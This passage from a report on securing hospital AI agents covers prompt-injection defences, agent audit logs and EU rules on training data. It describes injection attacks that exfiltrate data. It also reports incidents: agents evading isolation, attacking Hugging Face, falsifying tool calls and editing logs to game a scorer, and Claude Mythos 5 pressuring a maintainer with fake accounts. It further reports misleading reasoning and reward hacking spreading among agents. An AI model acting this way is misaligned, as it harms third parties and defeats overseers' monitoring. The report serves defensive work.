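Newer models may benefit less from these defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together, using CaMeL's separation of planning from data but none of its policies. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. Without any defence, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The authors warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading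 model tested.

On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The separation thus reduces completion less for stronger models, but it also seems less necessary for protecting them against known attacks. A hospital would still have a reason to limit who may read the data, because an agent can disclose a psychiatric note by mistake even without an attacker. The study doesn't show how such limits would affect task completion, since it left out the policies.

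These systems also need more computation. On the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL made the model read 2.8 times as much text and write 2.7 times as much, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The difference can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports charges for model use of $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with Fides on the same 17 tasks.

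Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to flow control because, in practice, many agents without it have to ask a person before every important action. When nobody is available to approve actions, such an agent completes 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks with the o3-mini model, while Fides completes 50.1%. Several of these researchers also built Fides, but the argument is good for a hospital that would otherwise make doctors approve every step, and weaker for one that would let an agent handle routine messages unsupervised.

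### Authorised release

When a label blocks legitimate work, someone may need to override it. Treating untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. Releasing confidential data to someone its label excludes is called declassification.

Prudentia, the system that Kolluri and colleagues built on Fides, lets the agent ask a person for endorsement. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items. The user can endorse the email once and let the agent carry out the list, instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia also gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid steps the system would block. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for Fides.

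Endorsement saves time but makes mistakes more harmful. A doctor who endorses a six-page letter without noticing a planted line on page five gives that line the doctor's authority. The tests don't measure this risk because they are based on the assumption that people would stop any harmful action.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification. They prefer to have a person approve each message because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. This suits the psychiatric note, since the doctor may want to warn the specialist about one drug without clearing the whole note for every later email.

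Garby and colleagues let the planning model make endorsements itself, but only while it writes the plan, before it sees any outside data. With its checks on, their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking attempts using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. It also completed 36 using Qwen3.7-plus, but only 30 when the researchers removed the model's ability to make endorsements.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels couldn't prevent this, because the plan had endorsed the file and a forged bill in it has the same label as a genuine one. A doctor who tells an agent to send whatever the specialist's letter requests takes the same risk.

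### Where the tracking stops

Flow control protects data only where the software can track it. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's interpreter. If a program changes a variable based on a secret, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. But a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. For instance, it can change the variable only if a bank balance is low, then send an email if the variable hasn't changed. The email reveals that the balance is high, and CaMeL lets it through. The planning model would have to write such a program, which is unlikely if it has seen only an honest user's request.

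Fides has a similar gap. It tracks the data in each message, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choices. If an agent contacts a cancer clinic only when a scan shows a tumour, the contact alone reveals the result. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because a stricter rule would prevent the agent from contacting almost anyone after reading confidential data.

Labels can also get lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three CaMeL agents summarise information about job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database survived in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The same could happen if the hospital's referral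 agent pasted the text of a scan report into its request to the summarising agent.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it. On the professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

Multi-CaMeL works only if every agent uses it. The specialist's clinic will receive the referral letter as ordinary text, without the hospital's labels. If the clinic has its own agent, its software will have to treat the letter as untrusted, even though it came from a colleague.

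## Logging what an agent did and on what authority

All the controls described so far have gaps, so the hospital will sometimes have to find out afterwards what its agent did and who had authorised it. An ordinary access log is often enough for a doctor, because an auditor can ask the doctor about anything the log leaves out. An agent's log has to contain more because, when questioned, the agent may no longer have the material it was working from, and it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened.

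### What each entry needs

Surapani and colleagues list what a system should establish at every tool call: whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on what target, within what limits and with what evidence. The log should record these details at the time of the call, because it may be impossible to reconstruct them later. The table compares an invented entry for the call that sends the referral letter with an ordinary entry for a doctor who opens the same patient's record.

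| Field | Access log: a doctor opens the record | Agent log: the agent sends the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:04 | 10:26:31 |
| User | Doctor 208 | Referral agent, version 3.2 |
| Purpose | Treatment | Referral, set by the doctor's click |
| Task | None | Referral order 5521 |
| Grant | None | Read patient 4417's records; send one letter to specialist 88; ends at 10:35 |
| Chain of delegation | None | Doctor 208 → referral agent |
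| Action and inputs | Open the record of patient 4417 | Email letter 17 to specialist 88 |
| Output | None | Mail server accepted message 90311 |
| Policy decision | None | Allowed under policy version 14; letter and recipient match the doctor's approval at 10:24 |
| Data used | None | Latest clinic note, medicines list, summary of the scan report |
| Link to previous entry | None | A code computed from that entry |

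If a second agent summarised the scan report, that call gets its own entry, which records the chain from the doctor through the referral agent to the summarising agent. The entry needs the policy version because the hospital may change its rules before anyone reads the log. Similarly, a query audit needs the database as it stood when the query ran.

The "data used" field records what information reached the agent, which the chain of delegation can't show. Surapani and colleagues separate the path that authority takes from the path that information takes. Suppose a planted line in a scanned letter led the agent to request a second email. The chain of delegation would look normal because the agent was working for the doctor, but the auditor could find the scanned letter in the data field. The field can list the documents the model had read, but it can't show which of them influenced the call.

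The hospital should log refused calls as well. If the agent tried to open 30 other patients' records and the database blocked every attempt, the hospital needs to know. Uchibeke's system writes a signed entry for every decision, whether it allows a call, refuses it or refers it to a person. The entry records the agent, the tool, the details of the call, the decision and the time. That is good evidence of what the agent was allowed to do, but the listed fields don't include the person who gave the task or the chain of delegation. Many organisations would also be unable to log the agent's purpose. In an industry study that Uchibeke cites, only 37% had controls that tie agents to a purpose.

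### Making changes visible

A log is weak evidence if the people or programs it covers can edit it without anyone noticing. Engineers deal with this using a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code. A small change to the text gives a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

c₁ = H(entry 1)

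c₂ = H(c₁, entry 2)

c₃ = H(c₂, entry 3)

In a toy version, a number stands for the text of each entry, and H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the entry's number, and keeps the last three digits of the result.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the clinic note | 417 | 7 × 0 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| 2. Open the psychiatric note | 236 | 7 × 417 + 236 = 3155 | 155 |
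| 3. Send the letter | 805 | 7 × 155 + 805 = 1890 | 890 |

An administrator who wants to hide the second step changes it to "Open the medicines list", which has the number 512. The code for that entry should now be 431, because 7 × 417 + 512 = 3431, but the log still has 155. If the administrator corrects that code too, the third one no longer matches, because 7 × 431 + 805 = 3822 gives 822 and the log has 890. The administrator can recalculate this code as well, which makes the forged chain consistent. But anyone who wrote down 890 beforehand will see that the log now ends in 822.

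The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the administrator's control holds a recent code. The hospital could send its latest code to a regulator every hour, which would leave at most an hour of entries open to rewriting. The toy function would be useless for this, since a forger could look for an entry with the number 1236 and get 155 again. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that gives the same code.

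### Letting an outsider check one entry

To check the first entry against the final code, an outsider has to recalculate the whole chain. This is slow for a large log and reveals other patients' data. A tree of hashes avoids both problems. For the same three entries, the hospital computes:

a₁ = H(entry 1), a₂ = H(entry 2), a₃ = H(entry 3)

b = H(a₁, a₂)

root = H(b, a₃)

It publishes only the root. It proves that the third entry is in the log by giving the outsider that entry and b. The outsider computes a₃ from the entry, combines it with b and compares the result with the published root. To check the first entry, the outsider needs that entry, a₂ and a₃. The number of codes in a proof grows slowly with the length of the log, and proving one entry in a log of a million takes about 20.

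A patient could use this to confirm that an entry about her file is in the official log, without seeing entries about other patients. The hospital would have to add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise a patient who received a₂ could hash guesses, such as "opened patient 5102's psychiatric note", until one matched. With a few more codes, an outsider can also check that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, so the hospital can't delete old entries undetected. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites.

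### What an intact log cannot show

Chains and trees show that an entry hasn't changed since the system computed its code, but not that the system logged every event. If the agent finds a route to the mail server that avoids the gateway, the gateway writes nothing and the chain stays intact. The guarantees in Uchibeke's system depend on the agent's software running the check before each call, and the system offers no protection if an attacker takes over that software. The hospital can look for missing entries by comparing the agent log with a separate record, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

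A valid chain can't show that the stated purpose was true either. If a doctor clicks "refer this patient" to get a summary of a neighbour's file, the log will record the purpose as "referral" and the chain will preserve that entry. The auditor still has to compare the access with appointments and other records, or ask whether it made sense as part of a plan to treat the patient.

A log entry can also be false from the start if the agent can interfere with the logging software, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

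### What the records showed about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

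From these records, the investigators could establish the order of events and which agents had coordinated the work, and they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had taken on work that came, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent, which OpenAI had given no authority over the rest. METR notes that agents may have treated such requests as instructions, and that one researcher thought their training to collaborate could explain this. A log that records the chain of delegation would reveal such unauthorized requests much sooner, because the chain would not lead back to a person.

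The names in the messages were less reliable, because the agents chose them and anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally posted as another. Some agents then started signing their messages, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A hospital should log the credential it has verified rather than the name an agent supplies.

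The transcripts had other gaps. They did not record when individual actions happened, so METR estimated the times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity. The investigators looked for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the shared system that agents had used to communicate, which erased the older messages on it.

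In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, agents deliberately falsified tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited log files they could access, but this did not affect the transcripts METR used, which a separate mechanism had recorded. A hash chain would have exposed changes to the files, but not the falsified calls, which were already false when they were logged. This is a strong reason for a hospital to have its records server and mail server keep their own logs of every call they receive.

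### How the incidents came to light

OpenAI had records of the attack while it was happening but did not know that its own agents were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert about unusual identity-related activity came on 19 July, and OpenAI found the evidence against its agents the next day.

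The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a problem in its own tests in a similar way. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. A review of 122 test runs then found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

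Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The model had internet access. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the model would take such actions in ordinary use.

In both cases, the first warning came from monitoring networks and accounts, not from a review of the agents' actions. The detailed logs became useful once the investigators knew where to look. The Record reports that AISI has since started scanning about 40,000 samples from earlier tests for similar behaviour, which may reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

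### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can store it with the tool calls. This could provide evidence of why someone opened a record, which access logs have always lacked.

The agents' written reasoning was very useful in the Hugging Face investigation. Agents often wrote that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR had AI analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the program that scored their test, or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts (an agent could have several motives). METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the same pattern appeared elsewhere in the reasoning. From the commands alone, an investigator might well have concluded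 that the agents were mainly stealing answers.

Experiments give reason for caution about relying on a model's written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. According to The Record, later work by METR found that such reasoning may still be highly informative. Task difficulty may explain the difference, since a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but would struggle to plan a long attack that way.

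The AISI case is more worrying because the reasoning was easy to read and wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. Yet it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. A reviewer who had only the original reasoning might have concluded that the attack was an honest misunderstanding.

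Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder and advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model wrote that nothing was real. According to The Record, AISI interpreted the model's reasoning as deceptive.

AISI could test the model's explanation because it could run the model again. METR could not do this for the model behind about 95% of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. A hospital should keep access to old versions of its agent, or at least get its supplier to promise that access. If the agent opened a psychiatric note and wrote "checking for drug allergies", an auditor can check whether the allergy list was already in its context. The auditor can also ask the same model, in a fresh session, whether that task required the note. If either check contradicts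 the written reason, that wouldn't prove what caused the access, but it would show that the reason deserves little weight.

Developers can also make the reasoning less useful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that when they penalised a model in training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. METR's agents tried hard to alter their recorded actions but made little effort to alter their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. Hospitals that penalise agents for what they write in their reasoning could lose their best source of evidence.

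### The cost of keeping and reading logs

Storage is the cheapest part of logging. A hospital agent that handles 500 referrals a day and makes 30 tool calls for each would produce 15,000 log entries. At 2 kilobytes an entry, the log would grow by 30 megabytes a day. Including a 200-kilobyte document in each entry would raise that to about 3 gigabytes, which is still affordable. Checking and signing also take time. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for each authorisation decision, or about 1.6 seconds for a referral's 30 calls.

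Reading the log costs far more. In six days, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the transcripts were often millions of words or word fragments long and a referral would need much less. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators missed for some time. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the AI review did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

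The reviewing model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. A hospital that uses AI to review its agent's log should at least choose a different model from the one the agent runs on, and have people read a random sample of the entries.

Full logs also create a privacy problem, because a log that includes the output of every tool call will contain copies of the psychiatric notes the agent opened. These copies need the same restrictions as the originals, with audit added to the permitted purposes. Since the hospital keeps the documents anyway, it can avoid most of the copying by logging each document's number and version with a hash of its text. But it has to store the agent's reasoning in full, because no other copy exists, and that reasoning may contain guesses about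 a patient's health that no doctor wrote down.

Auditors want to keep these entries for years, while the GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need and sometimes to erase it when a person asks. Deleting an entry would break the chain. A better design keeps the personal details in a separate store with a random number, and puts only a hash of the two in the chain. The hospital can later delete the details and the number without invalidating the chain, and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing.

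After that, nobody can find out what the entry contained, so an employee could use a deletion request to destroy evidence. The hospital should log each deletion and who approved it, and suspend deletion while it investigates a complaint.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires otherwise.

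Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require logs to record the purpose of an access, the permission that authorized it or the chain of delegation. HIPAA's audit-control standard doesn't explicitly require these details either.

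These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An agent that only writes and sends referral letters may fall into neither group. If it also decided how urgently emergency patients should be seen, it would probably count as high-risk.

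### Whether audit deters agents

Most hospital employees stopped snooping after they received an email saying that someone had noticed. The Hugging Face attack offers rough evidence of what agents do when they expect a check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their test without solving it. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them if they had got the answers improperly. But OpenAI ran no such check, and according to METR the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

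Because they expected a check, agents on the message board avoided the easy cheat and warned newcomers not to look at the answers, so that their transcripts would stay clean. But many of them then spent days looking for ways to make a false success look genuine, rather than returning to honest work. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

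METR found that agents' plans to alter transcripts always targeted the automatic scorer, and agents rarely wrote about evading people. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents did not ask people for help either. Only three to six considered reporting what was going on, and none reported it.

An objection raised beforehand worked better in at least one case. An agent asked the others for consent to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent refused because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. This is only one case, and both agents probably joined the attack anyway, but it favours asking for approval before a sensitive action over relying on the threat of a later audit.

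In November 2026, Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, which describes 17 preregistered experiments on how agents respond to the way other agents are treated. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept doing so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

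As a precaution, the hospital should keep records of improper actions, including blocked ones, away from its other agents. An agent that can search the log for examples of past referrals could learn from the improper ones. Even a record of a blocked attempt might teach an agent that cheating is an option, rather than that it is risky, as a person would learn from seeing a colleague caught. The Hugging Face attack did not test this.

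Audits can still influence the people responsible for an agent, who can correct its instructions, narrow its permissions or withdraw it. If the log shows the referral agent opening the record of a patient not assigned to it, the system should suspend the agent at once and let a person decide whether to restart it.

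## Permission to train on data

Suspending the referral agent stops its next tool call, but it doesn't undo training already done on its letters. Suppose the company that supplies the agent asks the hospital for 1,000 past referral letters, including this patient's, to train its next model. If the hospital agrees, the access log will show that a training program read the letters on a certain day for the purpose "training". That entry covers every later use of the new model, from writing referrals to pricing life insurance.

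The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, raises the same problem in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It warns that information a model has memorised "could be used directly for arbitrary purposes". Much of what a model learns from referral letters is harmless, such as the order in which cardiologists like to read a patient's history, but the developer can't easily separate that from one patient's rare diagnosis.

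### When the GDPR allows training

The hospital has to check that training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the letters. It also needs a legal basis for the training and an exception that lets it use health data.

Compatibility is easiest to establish for research, because the GDPR treats research as compatible with the original purpose. The EDPB has set out six factors for deciding whether a project counts as scientific research, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. A university team studying how often referral letters omit allergies would have a good case, but a supplier improving a product it sells would have a weaker one. If the supplier's project didn't count as research, the hospital would have to run the compatibility test. Training would probably fail that test and need the patients' consent or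 a specific law, because the letters contain sensitive data and few patients who see a doctor about chest pain expect a software company to train on their referral letter.

Private developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three conditions. The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The draft scraping guidelines give examples of how these conditions might apply. In one, a company collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without taking steps against misuse, and it can't rely on legitimate interest. Legitimate interest is generally available to a company that trains a text model only on freely accessible material that people have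 clearly made public, and that adds several safeguards.

A general-purpose model is harder to assess because its developer may not know what people will use it for. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* points out that the 2024 Opinion didn't deal with this case. The new guidelines recommend that the developer refer to the objective of the development, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external. The advice is workable, but "commercial, external" is much less specific than "treatment", and it describes the developer's project rather than what later users will do with the model.

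Legitimate interest is not enough for health data, which the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from using unless a separate exception applies. The EDPB accepts that an earlier court ruling may help developers who accidentally pick up some sensitive data while scraping, if they take measures to avoid collecting and spreading it. The hospital couldn't use that argument, because sharing 1,000 referral letters is deliberate.

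### When the model itself is personal data

If the finished model contains personal data, the GDPR still applies to it. Opinion 28/2024 treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that the model could reveal such data in answer to a query, even unintentionally. The assessment must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) add that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another.

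The Opinion also considers what happens if the developer trained the model unlawfully:

| Does the model retain personal data? | Who uses it | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer | Authorities decide case by case whether the later use is lawful |
| Yes | Another organisation | Authorities consider whether that organisation checked how the developer trained the model |
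| No, the developer has anonymised it | Anyone | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect its use |

A hospital that buys an agent should therefore ask where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. As the last row shows, an authority can penalise a developer that trained on letters without permission, but if the model is anonymous, the breach doesn't make the model unlawful to use. Patients then have no say over what the model is used for, although their privacy is protected.

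### The proposed change to the GDPR

The Council of the EU's October 2026 position would add Article 88bis, on AI, to the GDPR. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the article would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they build and run AI, but they would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. Training sets could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A developer that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

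The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article adds no material safeguards. It says the text would let companies assume their interest prevails, and that the right to object would apply even if the article didn't mention it. The second point is correct for training based on legitimate interest, which the GDPR already lets people object to, but according to Cornelißen, the new article would extend the right to AI processing on any legal basis. An objection may also come too late to have much effect. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a trained model.

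Under another proposed article, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, wouldn't count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people. If the hospital replaced names in the letters with codes and kept the key, the supplier might be able to treat the letters as ordinary data. That would be risky, because a letter about a rare disease in a small town can identify the patient without a name.

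None of this is law yet, and the member states have already changed their position once. In April they opposed writing legitimate interest for AI training into the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

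### Health-data permits

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, is the closest legal counterpart to purpose-bound access for training. It governs "secondary use", meaning uses of health data other than caring for the patient. Most of these rules apply only from March 2029. Some provisions, including those on permit templates and secure environments, apply earlier, from 26 March 2027, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*.

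Under the regulation, which is on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, the supplier would get the letters like this:

1. It applies to a national health data access body and describes its purpose. The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, as part of health research that aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals.
2. The access body checks that the data is necessary for the purpose. It allows pseudonymised data only if anonymised data wouldn't be enough. It normally has three months to decide.
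3. The permit describes the purpose in detail and names the data, the people who may use it and the end date.
4. Those people work in a secure processing environment, where each has a unique identity and the system logs their access and activities.
5. The access body reviews anything they want to download, and only non-personal data may leave.
6. The data in the environment must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry.

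The regulation also prohibits certain uses, such as advertising, setting insurance premiums and developing addictive products. The permit is much better than a database label because an official reads the stated purpose and can reject it. Outsiders also help to audit the environment. But only named natural persons may enter it, so an AI agent that runs training experiments would have to work under one of their identities, which would make the log less informative.

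Patients can opt out without giving a reason, but opting out doesn't affect existing permits. A permit can last ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. A patient who opts out a year after the permit starts might remain in the dataset for another 19 years. Countries can also let public bodies use opted-out data for certain public-interest purposes.

### Taking the model out of the secure environment

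The article on secure environments doesn't mention trained models. It allows downloads of non-personal data only, so users could download a model that counted as anonymous but not one that might reproduce a patient's details. The access body would presumably apply the anonymity test from Opinion 28/2024.

That test is much harder to apply to a model than to a table of averages. A thousand letters of 400 words each contain about 2.5 megabytes of text. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, more than 5,000 times as much. The model is easily large enough to carry the letters out, and an official can't find them by reading the parameters. The access body would have to attack the model to try to extract the letters, and a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the model can't leak them.

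The permit has much less influence once the model has left. The prohibited uses apply to health data obtained through the permit, and an anonymous model arguably doesn't contain any, so it isn't clear that an insurer using the model to set premiums would be breaking the regulation. A permit may include specific conditions, so the access body could address this in advance, for example by banning the supply of the model to insurers. It should also keep the logs for as long as the model is in use. The regulation requires it to keep access logs for at least a year, and other logs for as long as audits need them.

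### Records of where training data came from

A developer that wants to honour restrictions after training has to know which data went into which model. A data-origin record lists each document's source, the date, the terms of use and the models trained on it. Systems such as Policy Zones can carry a purpose label as far as the training program. The data-origin record has to track the data from there, so that a hospital that withdraws a letter can at least find out which models were trained on it.

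Records of permission to train on data are often poor. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and more than half of the licence labels had errors. A licence applies to a whole dataset and is much simpler than a purpose label for each patient.

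The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers are to name large public datasets and list the most heavily scraped websites, in most cases the top 10% by amount of content, but they can describe private datasets in general terms. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A patient could learn from the summary that a model's training data included licensed medical text, but not whether it included her letter.

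*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model's answer and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the training data, usually within seconds. This requires a full, searchable copy of the training data, which few developers would let outsiders use. A match only suggests where a passage came from, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents.

### Model parts that can be removed

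A developer can make removal easier by deciding in advance which parts of the model each piece of data may influence. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) split the training data into separate groups called shards and train a small model on each. The small models vote on every answer. If a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained that patient's data. The developer also saves copies of each model during training, so retraining can start from just before that data came in. The removal is exact because the new model is trained without the withdrawn data.

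With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the data. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If *k* patients withdraw and their data is spread randomly over S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)*ᵏ*)

For 20 patients and 20 shards, this is 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13. In tests, removal with this method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers, and 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a larger and harder image collection. The tests used classifiers, whose predictions are easy to combine by voting. Small models trained on a twentieth of the data would write poor referral letters.

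*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies a similar idea to language models. It starts with a model trained on public data. Each data owner then trains an extra part, called an expert, on its own data and hands over only the expert's parameters. During this training the public model stays frozen, and because every owner uses the same frozen model as a reference, the experts work together even though nobody trained them together. A router decides how much each expert contributes. At each layer with experts, the model computes

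output = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here x is the text so far, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output, which is zero for experts it doesn't use. To withdraw the hospital's letters, the developer deletes the hospital's expert and its entry in the router, which are the only parts of the model trained on the letters.

The researchers tested this with public data and seven specialised collections, including news, code and academic papers, that stood in for private data. The largest model had 37 billion parameters. Across 31 tasks, adding the experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% and outperformed earlier ways of combining separately trained models by 10.1%. When the researchers removed the news expert, performance fell on news but hardly changed on most other tasks.

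This is good evidence that an owner can withdraw a whole dataset, and a hospital could write the right to withdraw its expert into a contract. It does less for an individual patient, because if one of the 1,000 patients withdraws, the hospital has to retrain its expert on the other 999 letters. Deleting the expert also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. While the expert is in use, it can leak its training data. The researchers extracted about 0.7% of the documents they tried from one expert's training data, and they suggest that owners with sensitive data add noise during training (differential privacy), which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

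### Answers that depend on the user's permissions

Removable parts can also control who benefits from the data. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) divide an organisation's data into domains, each with a single set of access rules, and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each domain. When a user asks a question, ordinary software looks up the user's permissions and switches on only the matching adapters. A billing clerk's question would never reach the adapter trained on psychiatric notes, so the clerk could not extract those notes by rewording the question.

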